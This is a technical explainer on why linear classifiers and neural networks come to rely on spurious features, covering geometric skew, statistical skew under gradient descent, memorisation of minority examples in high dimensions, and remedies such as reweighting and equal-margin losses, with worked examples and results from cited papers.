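Discarding data can help. In the worked example, cutting the majority group to 10 pictures would probably remove all its hard examples. The remaining pictures would all have an intended value of 2, and the maximum-margin weights would be (0.5, 0). Although trained without hard examples, this classifier would classify a hard minority example correctly, with a margin of 0.25.

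### The theorem

Let κ = N_min/N_all. For any easy-to-learn task with c = 1, the informal version of Theorem 1 in Nagarajan and colleagues' paper bounds the spurious weight of the maximum-margin classifier:

1 − 2√κ ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/κ − 1

Both bounds come from comparing lengths. For the lower bound, the spurious feature adds at most w₂ to any margin, so when w₂ is between 0 and 1, the intended features must supply at least 1 − w₂ on every example. This takes a length of (1 − w₂)N_all, which cannot exceed the length of the shortcut. For the upper bound, the intended features must supply 1 + w₂ on the minority examples. This takes a length of (1 + w₂)N_min, which cannot exceed N_all because the intended-only solution is always available.

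The share p affects the bounds only through κ. As p approaches 1, the minority group and κ shrink, and the lower bound approaches 1. Flipping the spurious feature changes a margin by 2w₂, so an example with a margin of 1 would then end up near −1 and be misclassified. As p approaches 0.5, the groups become equal in size, κ approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches 0, so the classifier must ignore the spurious feature.

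In the worked example, κ = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the theorem allows any w₂ from 0 to 3. The true value, 0.6, is in this range, but the range is too wide to predict it. An inequality in the proof gives a tighter lower bound of 0.29. If the minority examples stay at 2 and the majority examples move, the exact weight is (1 − κ)/(1 + κ), which the next table compares with the bounds.

| κ | Lower bound | Exact w₂ in the example | Upper bound |
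|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 99 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.79 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The lower bound establishes reliance on the spurious feature only when κ is below ¼, while the upper bound is useful only when κ is fairly close to 1. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not intend the bounds to be numerically tight. In the example, the classifier starts to misclassify flipped hard examples when κ falls below ⅓, but the theorem gives no positive lower bound until κ falls below ¼.

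The full theorem includes the scale of the spurious feature, c. If c is very small, or if the intended feature already separates the data with a small weight norm, using the shortcut reduces the norm little or not at all. With c = 0.3 in the worked example, the maximum-margin weights are (1.47, 0.88). The spurious feature then contributes only 0.26 to a majority margin, and a flipped hard example is still classified correctly. The minority examples limit reliance on a large spurious feature even if they are all easy. Once c exceeds about 0.61, the feature's contribution stays at 0.6 however large c becomes, whereas under exact collinearity it rose to 0.9 at c = 3 and kept rising.

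### Changing the margin requirements

Copying the minority examples, a common remedy for imbalance, does not change the maximum-margin classifier because each copy repeats an inequality already in the optimization problem. In their slides, Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend copying only for the separate failure that occurs when gradient descent runs for a finite time. For geometric skew, they suggest changing the margin required for each group.

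One way to reduce this reliance is to multiply minority margins by a fraction s before comparing them with majority margins, which makes the minority group artificially harder. In the worked example, s = ¼ gives the weights (2, 0) and removes the reliance entirely, but s = 0.1 overcorrects to (4.4, −1.2), which penalises the background that used to help. The method also requires someone to label the minority examples, and according to the slides it can only partly help in high dimensions. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur, 2021) interprets existing robustness methods as remedies for one or the other of the two failures.

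Whitening, which does not need group labels, would not help here. Holstege and colleagues show that the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin, subject to every margin being at least 1. The weights (0.8, 0.6) already give both training groups a margin of exactly 1, the smallest allowed, so whitening leaves them unchanged. Whitening can't make up for hard minority examples that are missing from the data.

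### Experiments beyond the digit task

The theory applies most directly to another linear experiment, in which Nagarajan and colleagues predicted obesity levels from 20 features describing people's bodies and habits. In the original data, using public transport was almost unrelated to the label. Its weight made up 0.008 of the length of the maximum-margin weight vector, and the classifier made no test errors. They then selected a biased training set in which the transport feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The weight's share of the length rose to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. A fairly small weight on a spurious feature can therefore cause many errors, presumably because the other features place many people close to the boundary.

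One test of a neural network used CIFAR-10 photographs from all ten classes, with coloured lines drawn on them. Four lines with two possible values each gave 16 patterns, ten of which were used, one for each class. Half of the training images had the pattern for their class, and the other half had one of the other nine at random. A ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, scored 84.6% ± 2 on the training distribution and 72.5% ± 7 on a test distribution where the correlation between pattern and class no longer held.

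Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this drop to geometric skew, but the evidence is less direct than for linear classifiers. A ResNet has no simple equivalent of the weight vector's length, so they measured how far its weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the size of the training set under gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. It levelled off under Adam with a decaying rate, which they attributed to the decay. The network also trained for a finite time, so the separate failure of gradient descent could have contributed to the drop.

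In their cats-versus-dogs experiment, colour was not correlated with label. They removed the red channel from each photograph and split the brightness between the other two, with 95% in blue and 5% in green for a bluish picture, and the reverse for a greenish one. About 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish, chosen without regard to the animal. A ResNet scored 58% ± 7.5 on a test set of only greenish pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

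The spurious feature is the blue channel minus the green channel, which is a positive copy of the photograph in bluish pictures and a negative copy in greenish ones. A rule that recognises dogs from this difference works on almost all the training data but gives the opposite answer on greenish pictures. The sum of the channels is the intended feature because it is the original photograph in both cases. A minimum-norm classifier fitted only to bluish pictures would weight the blue and green channels 95 to 5. If the same photograph were greenish, its score would be about a tenth as large, so a smaller error from another source could change the classification. When 10% of the training pictures were greenish, the failure diminished.

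Checking for correlations between the label and visible attributes such as colour would have missed this problem. The problem also shows that geometric skew can occur outside the constraints, although the theorem does not apply there. Within the constraints, Nagarajan and colleagues argue that geometric skew and the finite-time failure probably account for every failure of linear models trained by gradient descent. They expect deep networks on realistic tasks to fail for other reasons too. Lynch, Kaddour and Silva provide some support for this in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*. They built a dataset with no spurious correlations that they could think of between interpretable factors, and classifiers still did worse on unfamiliar distributions than on the training distribution.

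## How gradient descent retains early reliance on a spurious feature

On the four-point dataset, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background no weight, but gradient descent reaches that classifier only in the limit of infinite training, so the background still has some positive weight at any finite time. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran logistic regression on the four points, the spurious share of the weight vector seemed to level off well above zero, and at a higher value when p was larger. They call the cause a *statistical skew*, in which the majority group has more examples than the minority group, even if its examples are no harder to classify.

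### An exact solution

The four-point problem is simple enough to solve completely. Let the spurious feature have scale 1, start both weights at zero, and use the exponential loss with infinitesimally small steps. Time t is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The loss is

L = p e^−(w₁ + w₂) + (1 − p) e^−(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ + w₂ is the margin of every majority example and w₁ − w₂ is the margin of every minority example. Each margin grows at a rate that depends only on its own value:

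d(w₁ + w₂)/dt = 2p e^−(w₁ + w₂)

d(w₁ − w₂)/dt = 2(1 − p) e^−(w₁ − w₂)

Integrating from zero gives

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt)

w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The spurious weight is half the difference between these two lines. It rises throughout training and approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. The intended weight is half their sum and grows without limit.

| Time t, with p = 0.9 | Training loss | Intended weight | Spurious weight | Spurious / intended |
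|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The ratio falls only because the intended weight outgrows the spurious one. Late in training, the intended weight grows like ln t, so halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time, and the slow decline is easy to mistake for a plateau. With a step size of 0.001, as in the logistic regression above, t = 1,000 is already a million steps.

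A larger majority raises the limit of the spurious weight. It also delays the effect of the minority examples, because their margin stays small until t is around 1/(2(1 − p)). At p = 0.999 that is t = 500, and the ratio is still 0.75 at t = 1,000 and 0.31 at t = 1,000,000. At p = 1 there are no minority examples, so the two weights stay equal, as they did under exact collinearity.

Logistic loss gives nearly the same result. For p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.76 at t = 1 and 0.17 at t = 1,000.

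### Why the early weight stays

At the start every margin is zero, so every example has equal influence on the gradient. The first step is therefore proportional to the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. That average is (1, 2p − 1), or (1, 0.8) when p = 0.9. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this is when gradient descent picks up the correlation. The gradients then shrink as the margins grow, and in their account later steps take exponentially long to remove the spurious component.

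The exact solution suggests a small correction to that account. The loss can be written as a product:

L = e^−w₁ × [p e^−w₂ + (1 − p) e^w₂]

The expression in brackets is the loss of a classifier that uses only the background, and its minimum is at w₂ = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The background therefore ends up with exactly the weight it would have had if the animal's shape had been unavailable. At that weight, each minority example has nine times the gradient of each majority example (for p = 0.9), which cancels the majority's advantage in numbers. Later steps do not remove the weight, though its relative influence shrinks as w₁ grows. Under logistic loss, later steps reduce the spurious weight slightly, from a peak of about 1.14 back towards 1.10.

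The scale of the spurious feature also matters less than it did under exact collinearity. If the feature has scale c, its weight w₂ converges to ln(p/(1 − p))/(2c), so its contribution to the score, cw₂, converges to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) whatever the scale. A larger scale only makes the contribution converge faster.

The maximum-margin vector here is (1, 0), so in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the entire spurious weight is in the remainder added to the log t term.

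### The general theorem

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the result to any easy-to-learn task, provided that the intended features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set. This condition rules out geometric skew. For gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on the exponential loss, the informal version says

The ratio cw₂ / |intended part of the score| is at least Ω( ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) and at most O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t ).

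Ω and O mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors for large t. In the four-point problem, the ratio approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t, which is the upper bound with a constant of ½.

The proof of the upper bound uses the same factorisation. Because the intended features are distributed identically in the two groups, they affect both groups' gradients equally, and the spurious contribution cannot exceed ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The intended contribution grows like ln t, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

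Both bounds are zero at p = ½, so without a correlation there is no reliance. They differ most as p approaches 1, where the numerator of the upper bound grows without limit but that of the lower bound only approaches ln 2. The full version of the lower bound is also weaker when some training examples have much larger margins than others. The theorem establishes that the reliance fades no faster than 1/ln t, but it doesn't determine the exact amount.

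### When the reliance causes errors

The classifier can put positive weight on the background without making mistakes. In the four-point problem, an animal on the wrong background has a margin of ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which is positive for every t > 0 and p < 1, so the classifier gets every such input right. It makes an error only if the flipped spurious feature grows, or the intended feature shrinks, until the spurious feature contributes more. For p = 0.9, the spurious feature would need to be 1.4 times its training size at t = 1, 5.8 times at t = 1,000 and 12 times at t = 1,000,000. Alternatively, the intended feature would need to shrink to below 17% of its normal size at t = 1,000.

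This makes statistical skew a milder problem than geometric skew, which can cause errors on flipped inputs of ordinary size however long training lasts.

How serious the slow convergence looks also depends on the measure. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves that gradient descent roughly aligns with the maximum-margin direction early in training, although exact alignment remains logarithmically slow. It measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the maximum-margin direction. For p = 0.9, this cosine is already 0.91 at t = 10 and 0.99 at t = 1,000. However, the spurious weight at t = 1,000 is still a sixth of the intended one, because the cosine is insensitive to small angles.

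### Isolating the effect by duplication

In ordinary data the two skews occur together, because a small minority group is outnumbered and also has few hard examples. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by copying examples, which increases a group's influence on the average gradient but does not change the maximum-margin classifier.

The digit task used two versions of each of 30,000 images, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. The feature was a second image channel with its pixels all on or all off. These 60,000 images formed a balanced control set. A skewed set of 330,000 images included extra copies of the majority images, so that they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. A fully connected network trained on the skewed set did worse than one trained on the control set when the test images changed the channel's brightness and its relation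 to the label.

The skewed set is 5.5 times as large, so training on it takes 5.5 times as many updates for the same number of passes through the data. In the linear theory, extra updates reduce reliance on the spurious feature. The comparison therefore probably understates the effect.

The CIFAR-10 version used the coloured lines from the ten-class experiment. Each of 5,000 photographs appeared once with each of ten line patterns, which gave a control set of 50,000. Copying the images whose pattern matched their class brought the total to 455,000. The paper describes this as another 10:1 ratio, but the counts give about 9:1. The ResNet trained on the skewed set was again less robust than the control network. The control network was not completely robust either, although its data had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this is due to something specific to how neural networks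 learn, so the difference between the two networks is better evidence of the effect of statistical skew than the total drop in accuracy.

A linear test on the obesity data avoids that complication. It used two training sets of 500 people, with the transport feature agreeing with the label for 75% of people in one and 85% in the other. Within each set, the group where the feature agreed and the group where it disagreed had the same number of distinct people, and copies made the first group larger. After 10,000 passes through the data, far more than a perfect fit required, the weight on transport was still approaching its final value near zero, and more slowly in the 85% set.

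### Reweighting the groups

Multiplying the loss on minority examples by p/(1 − p) corrects for the majority's excess influence on the average. This replaces p with ½ in the equations above, so the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training. Oversampling the minority has the same effect on average.

Reweighting works best when it starts at the beginning of training. Suppose that training with p = 0.9 is unweighted until t = 1,000, and the groups then get equal total weight. The spurious weight falls from 1.10 to 0.42 after another 1,000 units of time, and to 0.07 after 10,000. Undoing most of the early reliance takes several times as long as the unweighted training did, because the gradients have become so small.

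Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest weight decay as a remedy, which needs no group labels and speeds up convergence. In this example, though, training with a fixed penalty converges to the wrong weights. With p = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.001‖w‖², the weights settle at a ratio of 0.21. A penalty a thousand times smaller lowers the final ratio only to 0.10.

Reweighting does not help with geometric skew, because it leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged, as Byrd and Lipton point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). The exponential loss shows why the weights drop out. Multiplying an example's loss by q gives

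q e^−m = e^−(m − ln q),

which is the same as subtracting ln q from its margin. A ninefold weight subtracts 2.2. That is a large change when margins are around 1, but a negligible one when they have grown to 1,000.

The earlier example with hard majority points at (0.5, 1) and easy minority points at (2, −1) also has an exact solution. With p = 0.9, the ratio of spurious to intended weight at t = 1,000 is 0.83. Multiplying the minority's loss by nine lowers the ratio to 0.64, but both versions eventually approach the maximum-margin ratio of 0.75. Classifying a hard example with a flipped background correctly requires a ratio below 0.5. To reach that, the minority's loss would have to be multiplied by about 76 if training stops at t = 1,000 and by about 2,400 if it stops at t = 1,000,000, so no fixed multiplier keeps the ratio below 0.5 indefinitely.

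Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result that, for linear classifiers on separable data, fixed example weights change neither the limiting direction nor the 1/log t rate. The weights affect only the constant in the bound on the distance to that direction. This constant is smaller when the weights resemble the examples' shares in the maximum-margin solution. On the four points, each group's share is one half, so equal group weights make the constant smallest. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the negative result to a broad class of methods that adjust the weights during training. They also show that a small penalty does not help if it barely affects training accuracy.

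The conclusion depends on the shape of the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that example weights do change the limiting linear classifier if the loss decays polynomially with the margin instead of exponentially. With a loss of 1/mᵏ, a weight of q has the same effect as dividing the margin by q^(1/k). This rescaling keeps its relative size as margins grow, much like the group-specific margin requirements Nagarajan and colleagues propose for geometric skew.

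Experiments with neural networks broadly follow the linear pattern, though most weight classes instead of groups defined by a spurious feature. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights of up to 256 to 1. The class weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after enough training most of the differently weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Penalizing the size of the network's parameters restored part of the effect, as expected if the penalty stops the margins from growing. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four digits, two of which had a tenth as many examples as the others. The network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183 under the ordinary loss, but with reweighting it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified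 model of the network, both methods end at the same solution.

These results suggest combining reweighting with early stopping, but the right moment to stop may be hard to find. Hill and colleagues used oversampling or upweighting to balance groups in CelebA and in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. In both cases, accuracy on the worst-off group dropped sharply during training.

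## High-dimensional noise and perfect fitting of the training data

The worked examples so far had only a few features. Real inputs also contain many details that have nothing to do with the label, such as the exact pattern of grass in one photograph. The combination of these details is usually unique to each example, so a model can use it to *memorise* the example, which means classifying it correctly in a way that doesn't help with any other example. Memorisation lets a model fit the minority group without relying on the intended feature.

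### Larger models and the minority group

A model is *overparameterised* if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data perfectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers of increasing size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, weighting the loss so that every group counted equally. One task was to tell whether the person in a CelebA photograph has blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test group it handled worst. Networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features. Among models that fit the training data perfectly, the lowest was 42.4%.

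Sagawa and colleagues suggest that overparameterised models tend to learn solutions that require less memorisation. Their synthetic dataset has 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority group, with 100 very noisy intended features and 100 much cleaner spurious ones. The best rule based on the intended features alone gets about 16% of examples wrong, so a perfect fit would require memorising about 480 of them. A rule based on the spurious features gets only the minority wrong, so only 300 would need memorising. Large models relied on the spurious features, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. With groups of equal size, the spurious rule would leave 1,500 examples to memorise, and larger models then had lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

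This account also explains why discarding majority examples worked better than reweighting them. Discarding, unlike reweighting, changes how many examples the model must memorise under each rule. An overparameterised model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

In the synthetic data, however, the intended features are so noisy that the most accurate classifier would also use the spurious ones. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied data where the most accurate classifier would not use the spurious features. They found that trained models still relied on them, even when the models had fewer parameters than training examples.

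### What memorisation costs

Puli and colleagues add d noise features to the four-point dataset, drawing each independently from a standard normal distribution. As before, c is the scale of the spurious feature, and the intended feature equals the label, so neither group is harder to classify than the other.

Suppose there are n = 5,000 training examples, of which k = 15 are in the minority group, with d = 3,000 and c = 10. The designer's classifier puts a weight of 1 on the intended feature and 0 on everything else. Its weight vector has length 1, and every training example has a margin of 1.

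A classifier that ignores the intended feature can fit the same data with a much shorter weight vector. A weight of 1/c = 0.1 on the spurious feature gives each majority example a margin of 1 and each minority example a margin of −1. The noise features must therefore raise each minority example's margin by 2 to bring it to 1. If example i has label yᵢ and noise vector δᵢ, adding γyᵢδᵢ to the noise weights raises its margin by γ‖δᵢ‖². The squared length of a 3,000-dimensional noise vector is close to 3,000, so γ = 2/3,000 is enough.

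Different noise vectors are nearly perpendicular in this many dimensions, so for a rough estimate we can ignore the effect of each addition on the other examples. The 15 additions then have a combined squared length of kγ²d = 4k/d, and for the whole classifier

‖w‖² ≈ 1/c² + 4k/d = 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

The length is about 0.17, roughly a sixth of the length of the designer's classifier. Memorisation needs little length because each example has 3,000 small details that the classifier can use to fit it. The length needed per example falls as d rises.

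Because the noise vectors overlap, the weights need to be somewhat larger. The overlaps shift the margin of a typical majority example up or down by about 0.14. The worst-affected of the 4,985 majority examples loses about 0.52, leaving a margin of 0.48. Multiplying all the weights by 2.1 brings the smallest margin back to 1 and increases the length of the weight vector to 0.36, still far below 1.

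This does not quite settle which feature the maximum-margin classifier relies on more, because a classifier could rely mainly on the intended feature and use the noise to shorten its weight vector. Suppose the intended feature contributes at least as much as the spurious one, so that w₁ ≥ cw₂. The average margin over the training set is then at most about 2w₁ plus the noise weights' contribution through the average noise vector. The noise mostly cancels in that average, whose length is only √(3,000/5,000) = 0.77. An average margin of 1 therefore requires a weight vector of length at least 1/√(4 + 0.6) = 0.47. The memorising classifier has a shorter weight vector, so the maximum-margin classifier must rely more on the spurious feature than on the intended one.

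New minority examples have different noise, so the memorised details do not help with them. The memorising classifier gets nearly all of them wrong.

### The theorem and its constants

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes this argument general. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the maximum-margin classifier has cw₂ > w₁, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), whenever n > N₀ and

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁k log(3n) and c > C₂√(d/k).

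The condition on d provides enough noise to memorise the minority with small weights. The condition on c keeps the spurious weight's contribution to the squared norm, 1/c², small compared with that of memorisation. When both hold, the classifier gets at most half of new minority examples right, because their scores are spread symmetrically around w₁ − cw₂, which has the wrong sign. For minority examples in the training set, the noise features contribute more to the score than the intended and spurious features combined.

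Corollary 1 shows that the result can hold even when there are fewer parameters than training examples, if the minority group is small enough. This matters because practitioners rarely question logistic regression when they have more examples than parameters and one feature separates the classes perfectly.

The constants in the proof are too loose to be informative about datasets of ordinary size, so the simulations are better evidence there. C₂ is about 0.69, so c = 10 just meets the third condition in the worked example. But C₁ is more than five million, so the second condition would require about 800 million noise features, although the direct calculation shows that 3,000 are enough. With this C₁, the corollary applies only with more than 100 million training examples, even if only one is in the minority group.

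### Simulations with and without noise

Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features, c = 10 and 90% of examples in the majority group. They tested it on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed.

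Stopping training too early probably explains little of this. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹. In the four-point problem, which has no noise features, when gradient descent reaches that loss with the same majority share, the spurious weight is only a twentieth of the intended one.

With 200 features instead of 300, the classifier still put some weight on the spurious feature but got every test example right. A standard result on separating Gaussian data may explain why such a small change mattered. With 100 minority examples out of 1,000, it implies that the spurious feature and the noise can separate the training set once there are more than about 256 noise features. Below that number, any classifier that fits the data must use the intended feature. The threshold is lower for smaller minority groups, falling to about 52 noise features when there are only 10 minority examples out of 1,000.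 Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples is therefore a poor test of whether memorisation is possible.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of noise by training a model on similar data with and without noise features, using c = 5 and a 90% majority. The model learned the spurious feature first in both cases. Without noise features, it could reduce the remaining loss only by shifting weight to the intended feature, and it eventually classified new minority examples correctly. With noise features, it memorised the minority training examples and the shift never happened. They also proved that, for linear models with a very small weight penalty, predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature with probability approaching 1 when the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is large enough.

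A ridge penalty gives only limited help. In another simulation by Puli and colleagues, with 800 features, the best penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse. A tighter limit on the length of the weight vector favors the combination of spurious feature and noise, because that combination needs a shorter vector.

The failure also occurred in a small neural network that Puli and colleagues trained on 3,000 examples with 100 features. The network had a single hidden layer of 200 units, and it also scored below 40% on the test data. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons is critical for memorising minority examples. This is at least consistent with the linear case, where memorisation uses weights that have little effect on other examples.

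### Making all margins equal

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose pushing all margins towards the same value. The designer's classifier already has equal margins, whereas a classifier that relies on the spurious feature tends to give the majority larger margins than the minority. Ordinary logistic loss can approach zero despite this difference, as long as every margin keeps growing.

Theorem 2 states that if a linear classifier has fewer weights than training examples and gives every example the same margin b, then with probability 1 its weight on the intended feature is b and its other weights are 0. Requiring equal margins replaces the inequalities of the maximum-margin problem with equations. When there are more equations than weights and the noise is random, only the designer's solution satisfies them all. Exact least-squares regression on the labels would find the same solution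 for the same reason.

Puli and colleagues test four losses with this aim, each of which falls to a minimum as the margin grows and then rises. One matches logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then rises as its mirror image. Another is *spectral decoupling*, an existing method that adds a multiple of the squared score to the logistic loss. Its inventors had justified it with a theory in which different training examples are nearly perpendicular. That condition fails here, since two examples that share a label and a background have an inner product of 101 before noise. All four losses, including spectral decoupling, still solved the linear problem, with test accuracy at or near 100%.

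The larger experiments used CelebA hair colour, Waterbirds and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. For comparison, Puli and colleagues included two methods that first train an ordinary model and then use its behaviour to guess which examples are in the minority. Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast trains the second model to represent examples of the same class similarly, even if they seem to come from different groups.

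The first number in each cell of the table is worst-group accuracy when the researchers chose settings using group labels in the validation data. The second is worst-group accuracy when they had only class labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
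| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Equal-margin losses, lowest of four | 79.4% / 70.3% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 65.6% |
| Equal-margin losses, highest of four | 82.8% / 76.7% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

The advantage is clearest without group labels. This is also the more realistic case, because a developer who could label the groups would already know the spurious feature. However, each figure averages only two training runs, and the result for ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than nine points. The classes were also unbalanced, so the researchers let the target margin or the loss strength differ between classes and tuned those settings as well.

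### When the intended feature is not perfect

Theorem 2 assumes that the intended feature determines the label exactly and has the same strength in every example. If its strength varies, as it does under geometric skew, the model may need the spurious feature to give every training example the same margin. In the earlier example with hard and easy animals, the weights (0.8, 0.6) gave every training example a margin of exactly 1.

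Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) raise a related objection in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They study linear networks on clustered data, where examples that fit the spurious pattern form large clusters and the rest form small ones. They prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the decision boundary approaches the one squared loss would produce. That boundary can still depend mainly on the spurious feature, so they conclude that margin maximisation is not the only cause of this dependence.

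Their formula shows where the remaining reliance comes from. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. Under squared loss, the weight on the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data has size

π/(v + π),

where v is the average variance within the clusters. If v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The variance acts like a ridge penalty, and the directions it shrinks least are those of the large clusters.

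This does not contradict Theorem 2, because Lim and colleagues assume variance in every direction, so no single feature matches the label exactly. It does limit the theorem's scope. Equal margins remove the reliance that comes from preferring short weight vectors, but not the reliance that comes from noise in the intended feature.

CelebA is an intermediate case. Puli and colleagues trained a model on groups of equal size, looked at images it got wrong, and found many blond people whom the dataset labels as not blond. The equal-margin losses still improved worst-group accuracy, so they can help when the intended feature is imperfect, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

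### When every separating classifier fails

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, a paper they revised in 2024, argue that the trouble can lie in fitting the training data perfectly, whatever the margins look like. They consider data from two environments, such as two hospitals. An example with label y is

x = yμ_c + θyμ_s + noise,

where μ_c is the intended direction and μ_s is a spurious direction perpendicular to it. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and differs between the environments, so the spurious direction tracks the label more closely in one than in the other. The learner knows which environment each example came from.

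The *robust error* of a classifier w is its highest error rate over θ from −1 to 1. At a given θ, the average margin is w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s). If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, the average margin at θ = −1 is zero or negative, and the classifier is wrong at least half the time. An *invariant* classifier has w·μ_s = 0, so its error is the same at every θ.

Their Theorem 1 concerns classifiers that separate the training data with a *normalised margin* of at least γ. This is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, divided by the typical length of a noise vector. For any γ from just above zero up to 1/(4√N), where N is the total number of examples, there are settings in which all of the following hold with high probability:

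- a two-phase algorithm, which does not always separate the training data, has a robust error as low as one likes
- separating the data is easy, and simply averaging the examples, each multiplied by its label, does it
- every learning rule that separates the data with a normalised margin of at least γ has a robust error of at least ½.

Invariant classifiers that separate the data exist in these settings, and μ_c is one. But μ_c and μ_s point in random directions in a space with more dimensions than there are examples, and no learning rule can reliably distinguish μ_c from the other weight vectors that separate the data.

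### Why separation forces reliance on the spurious direction

The first part of the proof shows that only the span of the data (the set of weighted sums of training examples) matters. A learner may choose a weight vector w with a component outside the span, but the data contain no information about the directions of μ_c and μ_s there. The learner can only guess, and in a space with so many dimensions, a guess is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to both. That component therefore has almost no effect on w·μ_c or w·μ_s.

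The classifier is then effectively a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and a coefficient βᵢ. Since the noise vectors are long and nearly perpendicular, most of the margin of example i comes from its own term in the sum. Separating the data therefore requires coefficients that are positive, or at least positive on the whole in each environment.

Suppose θ = 1 in the first environment and θ = 0 in the second, so that every example from the first contains μ_s and no example from the second does. An invariant classifier ignores this spurious direction, so its coefficients on the first environment's examples must add up to about zero. But separating those N₁ examples with margin γ requires a sum of roughly N₁γ or more, so a classifier cannot both memorise them and ignore μ_s.

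The classifier could try to dilute the spurious component by putting larger coefficients on the N₂ examples from the second environment, which contain only μ_c. For a weight vector of length 1, those coefficients can add up to only about √N₂. If r_s and r_c are the lengths of μ_s and μ_c, this leaves a ratio of w·μ_s to w·μ_c of at least roughly

r_s²N₁γ / (r_c²√N₂),

apart from constant factors. The robust error is at least ½ once the ratio reaches 1.

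By the same formula, a smaller margin needs a stronger spurious signal to produce the same failure. With N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and γ equal to a millionth, the spurious direction would have to be more than 100 times as long as the intended one. The theorem also requires that θ in the second environment not be too negative, because if the spurious direction pointed the opposite way there, positive coefficients from the two environments could cancel. The result covers every value of θ in the second environment only when the first environment is thousands of times larger than the second.

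The theorem's practical implications are also limited because the proof requires a learner with no prior information about where μ_c lies. A network already trained on millions of other images may represent animal shapes more strongly than the details of individual pictures, and the theorem does not apply directly to such a network.

### A two-phase algorithm

Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by imposing invariance on data that the classifier has not memorised. Their algorithm splits the examples from each environment in half. It uses one half to build a separate classifier for each environment, by averaging the examples multiplied by their labels. It then combines the two classifiers with weights v₁ and v₂, which it chooses on the other half to maximise the average margin, subject to the condition that positive examples get the same average score in both environments.

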